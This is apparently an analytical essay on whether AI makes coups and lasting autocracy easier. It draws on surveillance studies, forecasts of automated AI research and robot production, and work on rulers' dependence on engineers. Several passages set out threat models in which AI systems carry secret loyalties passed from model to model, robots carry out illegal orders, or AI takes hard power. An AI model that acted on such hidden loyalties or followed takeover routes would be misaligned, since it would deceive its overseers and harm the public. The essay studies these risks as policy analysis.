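In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, an article for the website Lawfare, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2025) argues more directly that automating a police force reduces a commander's dependence on people. An automated force needs far fewer people than an ordinary one, so a commander who wants a monopoly of force in an area has fewer officers to win over. In the extreme case, one person could control the area with no human allies. Tokson adds that automation removes potential whistleblowers.

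Reducing the number of officers who know about an abuse can make leaks much less likely, even if nobody becomes more loyal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each officer who knows has a 1% chance of exposing the abuse, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret is 0.99^*n* for *n* officers, which is about 0.004% with 1,000 officers and about 61% with 50.

Tokson's second point is that automated systems would follow orders that human soldiers might hesitate to carry out. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Staff and lawmakers blocked the doors, and the soldiers did not fire. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle and asked whether he wasn't ashamed, and he backed away.

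The two points belong to different stages of the technology. For AI's lack of hesitation to matter, AI has to do the soldiers' work itself, and no current surveillance system does. The Chinese patrol robots Tokson describes recognise a wanted person but only follow him until the police arrive. Monitoring, by contrast, can already reduce the number of officers. *AI-tocracy* finds that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of those recruits did desk work. That fits Tokson's argument, though lower recruitment does not show that a force could be small enough to consist only of loyalists.

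Tokson says these changes make autocracy easier both to establish and to maintain. South Korea is an example of the first, because Yoon was trying to seize power. The surveillance part of the argument supports the view that tools for keeping power will arrive early. Tokson thinks pervasive monitoring makes both coups and mass protests harder to organise, so a ruler who installs it early may prevent some attempts to seize power before they can begin.

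### False alarms and missed threats

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that monitoring can deliver this much. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold above which it flags someone. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who then resent the regime, while a high one spares the innocent but misses real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

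The dilemma is sharpest when threats are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are organising against the government. The police scan everyone with a system that detects 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. The list then contains

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 organisers, and 9,999,000 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000 other people.

Fewer than one in a hundred people on the list are organisers, and ten organisers are missing from it. The police could raise the threshold so that only 0.1% of people are wrongly flagged, which would cut the false alarms to about 10,000. But if detection then fell to 70%, they would miss 300 organisers.

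Anastasopoulos and Lian also ask how far a regime should let the algorithm act on its own. Acting without human review is fast, but a small error rate harms thousands of people. If officers check each alarm, the alarms pile up and the regime loses that speed.

The work these alarms create depends on how often the police scan. If each alarm took an hour to check, 101,000 alarms would occupy about 50 officers for a year, a small number for a country of 10 million. If the system scanned everyone every day and produced a new list of that length each time, the police would need about 12,600 officers working eight-hour days to check every alarm.

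A regime can also use the alarms to rank suspects rather than arrest everyone on the list. A one-in-a-hundred chance that a flagged person is an organiser is poor grounds for an arrest, but it is about a hundred times the rate in the general population. If the police run a second test of the same accuracy on everyone flagged, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, about 980 organisers and 1,000 other people remain, so roughly half the list is right. A third such test leaves about 970 organisers and 10 others.

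Independence between the tests is a strong assumption. A woman whose brother organises protests may show up in phone records, location data and bank transfers for the same innocent reason, so every test would wrongly flag her. The gain from further tests is therefore smaller than these figures, but it need not be small. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can sort leads for human review and identify people already under suspicion. The Moscow arrests were an example of the second use, because the police were looking for people who had protested before.

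The authors also claim that better AI can never solve the problem. The arithmetic alone doesn't establish that, because a system that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 would produce about 100 false alarms in the same scan. Their stronger reasons concern the data. People who know that the police watch for certain words or journeys change their habits, and local officials who want to look competent hide bad news or inflate threats. Zero Trust's developers also met the second problem, and said the system could catch some invented data by comparing sources. This suggests that a ruler can reduce the distortion without removing it.

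### When a regime doesn't mind false arrests

Some regimes may accept or even want false arrests, because more people are afraid when innocence doesn't protect them. IJOP flagged people on arbitrary grounds, including changes in their facial expressions, which led to mass detention. China kept and expanded the system, which a government that cared about accuracy would have considered a failure.

Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that false alarms build anger, and their main example is China's pandemic controls. A colour-coded health app determined who could travel or leave home, and sometimes sent people into quarantine without explanation. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them protesting about frozen bank accounts. Nationwide protests followed in November, and in December the government lifted most restrictions. PRIO's *AI is neither the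 autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* likewise suggests that tools of control may create the discontent they are supposed to suppress.

The Henan case is a weak example of algorithmic error, since officials apparently changed the codes on purpose, but it shows the danger of abusing a system that everybody has to use. The contrast with Xinjiang suggests that how much false alarms hurt rulers depends on who suffers them. In Xinjiang they fell on a minority, while the health codes affected almost everyone. Rulers can probably survive many mistakes if they can confine them to an isolated group, but scanning a whole population for hidden opponents puts the majority at risk too.

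### Less protest and longer rule

Surveillance can also discourage people from speaking openly, even without arrests. *Surveillance Silences the Informed* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Those reminded that the government could see what they did online were 3.3 percentage points more likely than the control group to choose "prefer not to answer" on three sensitive political questions, but no more likely to on a harmless question about working hours. The difference was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and close to zero among the rest. Telling people that encryption protected their answers did not make them more open.

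Refusing to answer a survey question is very different from staying home during a revolt, but the result suggests that surveillance silences the better informed, who might otherwise let people know how many others share their views. This silence can also mislead a government, which may take fewer complaints to mean fewer opponents. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) makes the related point that each side acts on what it expects the other to do, so studying either side's technology alone can give the wrong answer.

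Across many dictatorships, Frantz and colleagues find that digital repression, which includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as AI, is associated with a lower risk of protest. It is also associated with more torture and imprisonment, so rulers seem to add it to older methods rather than replace them. *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?* (2025) similarly links heavy covert repression to the spread of digital technology in countries with a history of open repression.

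The evidence that any of this keeps rulers in power longer is much weaker. Frantz and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant association. According to Democracy Digest, the same three researchers also found that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since then. But much else changed around 2000, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of digital tools, let alone that of AI.

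Iran shows how far monitoring can fall short. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions protested in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have passed 30,000. The cameras didn't prevent the revolt or put it down, and the government's survival depended on men willing to shoot protesters.

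Surveillance inside an army could both hinder and help a coup. Officers who suspect that software reads their messages will be slower to join a plot, but they will also be slower to ask one another whom they support. If Singh is right that plotters win by convincing each officer that the others have already joined, officers who don't talk to one another may be easier to bluff.

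## The case that both arrive almost together because AI speeds up AI research

The two arguments so far depend on capabilities continuing to arrive at roughly today's pace, which would preserve a gap of years between one technology and another. Automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI with little or no human labour, could change that. If a decade of progress took one year, robots that replace soldiers might arrive soon after the tools for hacking an army, and the order would matter much less.

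Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the main steps in a report for Forethought. Once an AI system surpasses human experts at AI research, its developer can set a huge number of copies to work on the next model. That model is a better researcher, so its successor arrives sooner. The copies can also work on improving hardware. They write that superhuman skills at persuasion, planning, hacking and weapons design might then "appear around the same time". Their wider list of dangerous capabilities includes public administration and the control of military systems, which are useful for keeping power as well as seizing it.

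The paper presents this as a possibility and doesn't compare the two phases. The claim that seizure and entrenchment will become possible almost together is an inference from its argument.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the argument to technology in general. In their model, fitting a century of progress into a decade takes about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or roughly a doubling every year, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The decade begins only when AI's research effort matches humanity's. They raise the effort required to allow for slow physical experiments, and still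 think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments to speed up less, and people to hardly speed up at all. They compare a tenfold acceleration to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments, courts and procurement offices would have only those waking hours to make decisions, so a capability could reach the first stage of arrival, shown in tests, long before a state deployed it at scale.

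### Three ways one person could control the AI

Forethought names three risk factors for AI-enabled coups, and automated AI research makes all of them worse.

Singular loyalties, where an institution's leader has its AI workforce trained to obey him personally, are the most visible. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first when they conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, including some that could enable a coup.

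An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Today it would take a lot of technical work to put such a loyalty into a leading model, and the staff who did it could expose the executive. If AI did the research, the executive could order it to build the loyalty into the next model and have each model pass it on to its successor, and one of those models might eventually run an army's weapons.

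Exclusive access to the strongest AI becomes more valuable as research speeds up. If progress ran at ten times today's pace, a company that kept its best model to itself for six months would be ahead by as much progress as now takes five years.

Both kinds of loyalty matter mainly after governments or armies deploy the AI, but people with exclusive access can use it on the developer's own computers. They could use it to plan a conventional coup or an executive coup, or to design weapons and build a private force in secret. The secret force is the only one of Forethought's four routes to a coup with military AI that doesn't depend on the state's army having automated first, though the force still has to be built.

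### What a speed-up does to the gap

A simple calculation shows how far faster research could bring the two kinds of capability together. Suppose that AI is already good enough at persuasion, hacking and planning, and that robots able to replace soldiers and police need *R* more years of research at today's pace. If AI makes that research *s* times as fast, it takes *R*/*s* years. Manufacturing the robots and putting them into service then takes *B* years, so

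gap = *R*/*s* + *B*.

With *R* = 8 and *B* = 3, which are illustrative numbers and not estimates, the gap changes as follows.

| Speed-up (*s*) | Years of research (*R*/*s*) | Years to build and deploy (*B*) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3 | 3.8 |

A fourfold speed-up in research saves six years. Going from fourfold to tenfold saves only another 1.2 years, and no research speed-up can bring the gap below three years, because building and deployment take that long.

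The gap could easily be larger than the table suggests. Some research consists of field trials that AI can't speed up. If these take up two of the eight years, a tenfold speed-up of the other six leaves 2.6 years of research and a gap of 5.6 years. The speed-up may also start late. If the software capabilities arrive three years before AI research is automated, the first three years of robot research proceed at the old pace, the remaining five are compressed into half a year, and the gap is 6.5 years. AISI's results suggest that hacking, at least, is already advancing ahead of the automation of AI research.

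But construction doesn't have to wait for the research to finish. A government could buy robots with mediocre software and update them later. If it had all the robots it needed by the time the software was ready, *B* would drop out and the gap in the tenfold case would be less than a year. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) supports this possibility by noting that industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Engineers had to program every motion in advance because the arms could neither see nor think. The floor therefore holds only if buyers wait for good software before ordering the hardware.

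### How fast factories could produce robots

Forecasts of how fast robot production could grow range from a doubling every few years to a doubling every week.

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, leaving permits aside, a power station or high-tech factory now takes about one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in ten months. In their example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and spend three-quarters of their capacity doing so, so the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. They think much faster growth is possible, because a $100,000 robot that replaced a worker on $50,000 a year could work round the clock and pay for itself within six months. For peak growth, they cite fruit flies, which can double their biomass in less than a week.

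In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case that the whole economy could double every week. In their account, a slower phase comes first, in which AI directs human workers. They also consider whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a build-up.

Binder's estimate uses the most data. He took US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and calculated how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and most output went into more machines. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. He assumed no new technology, which probably makes his estimate of growth too low.

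That rate applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, total production would take several years to double and electricity generation would take about four years. Robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. His timeline also starts only when AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, and he doesn't think current systems are close to that.

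A fraction of an army can be enough for a coup, so a coup needs far fewer robots than running a national economy or holding a whole country. If holding the country takes 100 times as many robots as seizing the capital, the stock of robots has to double log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 times between the day a coup becomes possible and the day the ruler can do without human soldiers and police. That takes 6.6 years if the stock doubles every year, 3.3 years if it doubles every six months, and less than seven weeks if it doubles every week.

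The two phases arrive nearly together only under the most extreme production forecasts. On Binder's figures, a small group could have enough robots to seize power years before it had enough to hold a country without human help. In the meantime it could rely on human police, but they could refuse its orders. Binder thinks full automation, at the end of the build-up, could make every state like an oil state, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes.

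### How much of AI research AI already does

This case depends on AI research speeding up, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of that research their models do. In September 2026 Anthropic released a prototype index that grades tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

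An obvious weakness of the index is that Claude models graded Claude's own contribution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how people and AI had carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the grades. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come entirely from the grading, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

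The share of tasks that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. Research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. If robot research sped up by the same amount, the gap in the earlier example would shrink from 11 years to about 9. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people have to check what it produces. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

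*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects other measures. In April 2026 Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions in their work with those of its models. Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much OpenAI values the help, but it measures research inputs rather than output, and the starting share may have been tiny.

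Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which experiment to run, so the test doesn't show that AI can do original research.

Anthropic's staff have also estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive, but there are good reasons to distrust such estimates. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it. This matters here because the gap between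 seizure and entrenchment starts to shrink as soon as *s* rises above 1.

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls their releases "patchy" and voluntary, and warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

A modest speed-up would narrow the gap by a few years. For the phases to arrive almost together, each improvement in AI probably has to cause a further one at least as large. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this happens if doubling research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. The same chips can then do twice as much research, and the process repeats. If each doubling of effort yields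 only half a doubling in quality, the gains shrink with each round, and the total approaches 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 doublings of effort. 80,000 Hours says that past data are consistent with either outcome, and that there is a good chance the loop sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, tried to test this with recent figures. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress gets faster without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. In their model that requires

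return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, and estimate the last term at about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

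Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) − 1). To reach the threshold, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. The economists conclude that the loop isn't currently self-sustaining. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the current gain.

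The result is sensitive to the numbers. The economists also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, counting improvements to every part of training. With that figure, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But if AI has only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4% per point, below both thresholds. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

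Forecasters asked in August 2025 thought a large acceleration plausible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. These forecasts don't directly conflict, because a system could do all the research and still have to wait for chips to run its experiments.

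Companies and governments could also slow the process on purpose. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, and that OpenAI had paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. President Trump, however, rejected new rules.

Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration in the near term would more likely be narrow than broad. AI would improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as software and mathematics, and more slowly at everything else. Hacking mostly belongs with the fast tasks, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked. Winning over a general, running a ministry and policing a district belong with the slower ones. A narrow acceleration would therefore make hacking arrive sooner without speeding up most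 of the other capabilities, which would widen the gap between the first to arrive and the last.

The economists also suggest that rapid technological change might temporarily give political elites much more power, which they could use to capture institutions that had fallen behind. A president might be able to complete an executive coup before courts and regulators had adapted, while the robots that could replace his soldiers were still years away.

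## The case that rulers will go on needing people in both phases

The views so far differ on when AI will be able to do the work of soldiers, police and officials. A fourth view is that plotters and rulers will need people whatever AI can do, though perhaps fewer of them and with different skills. Nobody has argued this at length for both phases, so the view given here is an inference from work on each. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier write about rulers who already hold power, while Steckler writes about taking power by force.

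### Why dictators hire mediocre people

Dictators often prefer loyal subordinates to able ones, even though this makes the state run worse. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and their Viziers*, built what the political scientist Gehlbach calls the first model of it. They argue that an able vizier, or chief minister, is dangerous because he is better at judging which plotters are likely to win.

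Suppose, with invented numbers, that plotters approach a vizier and that one plot in five would succeed with his help. Joining a successful plot is worth 10 to him, joining a failed one costs him 10, and staying loyal is worth 0. If he can't tell the plots apart, joining is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 to him, so he never joins. If he can judge them perfectly, he joins exactly the plots that will bring the ruler down. In between, suppose that he judges a plot correctly with probability *p*. Among the plots that look promising to him, the share that would succeed is

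0.2*p* / [0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*)],

which passes one half when *p* passes 0.8. The ruler is therefore safe with a vizier who is right less than four times in five, and in danger from a better one.

Threats don't solve the problem, because a ruler can punish a traitor only if he survives the plot. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers, especially weak ones, give up competence to get loyalty. In a later model, they find that repression makes this worse. Repression reduces the threat to the ruler but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he cares even more about loyalty and makes worse decisions. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of them called the earlier work a "toy model" and warned that such models are often no use for precise forecasts.

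Subordinates can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that dictators worry less about a competent army staging a coup than about it standing aside during a popular uprising. Such an army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to save the ruler.

### Watching subordinates or doing without them

*The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) argues that dictators can use AI to escape the trade-off by monitoring their subordinates or replacing them.

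Monitoring helps because it can expose a traitor while the ruler can still punish him. In the example above, a ruler who catches more than half of all traitors before their plots succeed can safely hire even a vizier with perfect judgement, because the vizier will stay loyal.

Local officials managed to switch off China's Zero Trust, an early attempt to use AI to monitor officials. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, thinks newer tools threaten an important protection for democracy: civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't fully see what they want or do. AI can merge and analyse records that used to sit in separate systems, which lets leaders find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. The political scientist Molly Roberts, interviewed by Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, adds that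 a government may no longer have to rely on human informants with interests of their own. She also expects the people under surveillance to adapt, as they have adapted to censorship.

Gunitsky and Schneier use Russian television as an example of AI replacing people. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. In 2024 Margarita Simonyan, the head of the RT network, said that AI had generated the faces and voices of a growing number of its presenters. She later said that such presenters need no salary and can't be arrested. But Ovsyannikova was an editor, so artificial presenters alone would not have kept her off the air. To remove that risk, a broadcaster would have to replace everyone with access to the studio.

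### The engineers behind the system

Gunitsky and Schneier's main objection is that AI systems need people too. A small staff of engineers and data scientists has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the staff's work is too technical for the ruler to judge. He therefore depends on a smaller group that he understands less well, instead of on many unreliable people.

These engineers also decide which information reaches the ruler, in what form, and which threats the system flags. They can change the software that selects posts to censor and people to arrest, possibly without the ruler or his aides noticing. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that was supposed to protect the emperors but sold the throne.

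The earlier example of a police force searching for 1,000 organisers shows how hard such sabotage could be to spot. Raising the threshold for flagging people cut false alarms but let many more organisers escape notice. A disloyal engineer could make the same change and present it as an improvement. The ruler would see fewer complaints about wrongful arrests but wouldn't see that more organisers were missing from the list.

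Gunitsky applies this to the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow in 2023, when Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software that sorts intercepted messages, camera feeds and regional reports. Engineers who had struck a deal with the challenger could help without fighting, by delaying an alert for a few hours or letting a recognition system fail at the right moment. The next ruler would probably want to keep them on, as with the competent army in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*.

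A system can also fail without any disloyalty. Roberts describes an argument by the political scientist Eddie Yang that censorship weakens a government's own AI. If people censor themselves, the software has few examples of dissent to learn from. In a crisis, people suddenly say things it has never seen, and it can't recognise these as dissent. The ruler would then need his engineers most urgently when they had the best opportunity to desert him.

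### What Russia gave its IT workers

Russia's treatment of its IT workers is the main evidence that rulers already feel this dependence. IT workers began leaving the country after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The government responded with favours rather than threats. It deferred their conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When Putin ordered a mobilisation seven months later, they received waivers.

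Gunitsky explains that a government has to make concessions to keep its whole pool of engineers, even though a few can run an AI system, because it can't know in advance which ones it will need and can't train new ones quickly.

The case shows that scarce workers can extract good terms from a dictatorship, but it is weaker evidence that they can influence who rules. Russia's IT workers won exemptions for themselves, and the war continued. Russia needed them to keep banks, telephone networks and ordinary businesses going, whether or not any of them worked on surveillance.

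Much of their bargaining power probably came from being able to leave. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models a subordinate who repeatedly chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of surviving. A programmer who can find work abroad has less to lose from disloyalty than a police chief whose career depends on the regime. A ruler can make leaving harder by closing the border or holding passports, but this may also discourage young people from training for the job.

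### Renting AI from abroad

*The AI Autocrat* assumes that the engineers are the regime's own people. Gunitsky has since pointed out that most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, but OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate it under American law.

A foreign government can cut off such a service. Schneier recounts that Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ministry that had handed its daily work to the model would have lost access for more than two weeks because of a decision unrelated to it.

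Gunitsky compares foreign AI companies to the foreign guards that rulers have long hired to protect themselves from coups. Byzantine emperors used Varangians from northern Europe, and Bahrain has staffed its police mostly with Pakistanis. Foreigners have no local following and no relatives in a rival faction. But the Varangians had no powerful home government directing them, whereas an American company has to obey the US government. Renting AI from abroad may therefore make a palace coup less likely while giving a foreign state more power over the ruler.

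This dependence is strongest for a ruler who needs the best models. Open-weight models trail them by only a few months, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a government has already downloaded, though the government still needs chips, electricity and people to run it. Many kinds of surveillance also work with much older technology, so a foreign supplier could damage an ambitious plan to automate a state while its face-recognition cameras kept working.

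### How much of Steckler's argument applies to human plotters

Steckler argues that seizing what he calls hard power would be much harder for AI acting on its own than takeover scenarios imply. AI would have to want power and be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. He says it could try to take control of existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or frighten the armed forces into standing down. He accepts that none of the obstacles is insurmountable alone, but thinks that together they make the worst scenarios unlikely.

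Two of his three preconditions matter much less when people use AI to take power. Plotters already have a motive, and a head of state doesn't have to wait for others to be careless, because he can order the army to adopt AI and choose who controls it, though officials and officers may resist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI takeover requires four independent conditions with a 50% chance each: a motive, careless humans, an army that depends on AI, and the ability to beat whatever forces remain. All four hold about 6% of the time. If a president already has the motive and doesn't need anyone to be careless, only the last two conditions remain, and the chance is 25%.

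The physical obstacles to replacing soldiers largely apply in both phases. Steckler notes that most drones with AI features still have human pilots and use narrow software rather than general-purpose models. A president who wanted an army without soldiers would have to replace much of its equipment, which armies do slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete.

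The size of the armed forces is a weaker obstacle to a coup. Steckler cites more than two million US troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. An AI system trying to defeat the whole military would have to deal with all of them. Plotters only have to control a few places in the capital and keep everyone else from intervening, and troops on another continent could hardly arrive in time.

Successful coups have usually depended on getting armed forces to stand down, and human plotters also have a clear advantage here. A general has never faced a demand from a machine to stay in barracks, whereas the same demand from a defence minister may be a lawful order, or look like one. AI could help the minister decide whom to call and what to say, but success would still depend mostly on his authority and the obedience of some of his subordinates. Steckler's argument is therefore strong evidence against a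 coup without people, but much weaker evidence against one in which AI helps people.

A regime still needs armed people after a coup. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a regime that can see dissent must still suppress it. Even with excellent surveillance, it relies on men who can shirk, defect or disobey.

### If AI can look after AI

Gunitsky limits his claim about engineers to the foreseeable future, and says a prominent AI researcher told him that AI systems would soon be fully autonomous. Forethought had already argued in a report that such systems could replace even the loyal supporters of a coup, which would give the new rulers an unprecedentedly stable grip on power. Truex quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who makes a point similar to Tokson's, that AI would carry out cruel orders that people might refuse.

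If AI systems can do AI research, they can probably maintain a surveillance network too. But the ruler still has to know whether the systems are loyal. A ruler who couldn't judge his engineers' work can't judge the work of the AI that replaced them. If the system had a secret loyalty of the kind Forethought describes, he would depend on the people who built it, even if they had left years before.

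A ruler could ask several AI models to check one another for hidden loyalties. If each of three models has a 50% chance of finding one, and their chances are independent, at least one model finds it 87.5% of the time. The chances are least likely to be independent when the same company built all three. The risk of hidden loyalties would not restrain a ruler who had led the AI company himself, because any secret loyalty would probably be to him.

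### Whether a few engineers can restrain a ruler

Even if rulers still need engineers, the engineers may do little to restrain them, because there would be few of them, and 50 officials are easier to control than 1,000. A ruler with $1 billion a year to spend on loyalty could give 100,000 soldiers $10,000 each, or 200 engineers $5 million each.

On the other hand, one engineer may be able to do more damage than one soldier. Suppose 20 engineers can each disable the system alone, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18% a year. The ruler can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve every change. If the engineers work in ten fixed pairs and each acts independently, the chance that both members of at least one pair turn against him is about 0.1% a year. Colleagues who trust each other could get around this rule by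 working together, but it lets even a ruler who knows nothing about software limit what any one engineer can do.

The number of people rulers would need is also uncertain. A passage in the online discussion *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes a future in which the most effective states in war depend on tens or hundreds of powerful technologists who can motivate thousands or tens of thousands of AI engineers, while everyone else loses nearly all their influence. The technologists and engineers would far outnumber a palace guard but would still be a tiny part of the population.

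That loss matters because the engineers' power to betray a ruler doesn't necessarily protect the public. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd save the people in it, but engineers who hide a plot may only replace one dictator with another, who will need the same surveillance system and the same engineers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even incremental replacement of human labour can weaken people's control over the state, including control through voting. A ruler could therefore still depend on a few specialists, and fear them, long after he had stopped needing most citizens' cooperation.

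## Whether skill at persuasion and planning in tests amounts to skill at taking power

As long as plotters depend on other people, AI can help them mainly by persuading those people and by planning what to do and when. Researchers have tested AI persuasion in large experiments on the public but have hardly tested political planning, so claims about planning rest on indirect evidence from software tasks, forecasts and games.

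### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who had a record of persuading others. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic. The study's four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

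The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than the control chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. AI beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above AI's average.

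Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at each point in their own conversations. They improved by one point, which could have been chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Limiting it to human length and speed made far more difference than the coaching, and it then did no better than the coached debaters.

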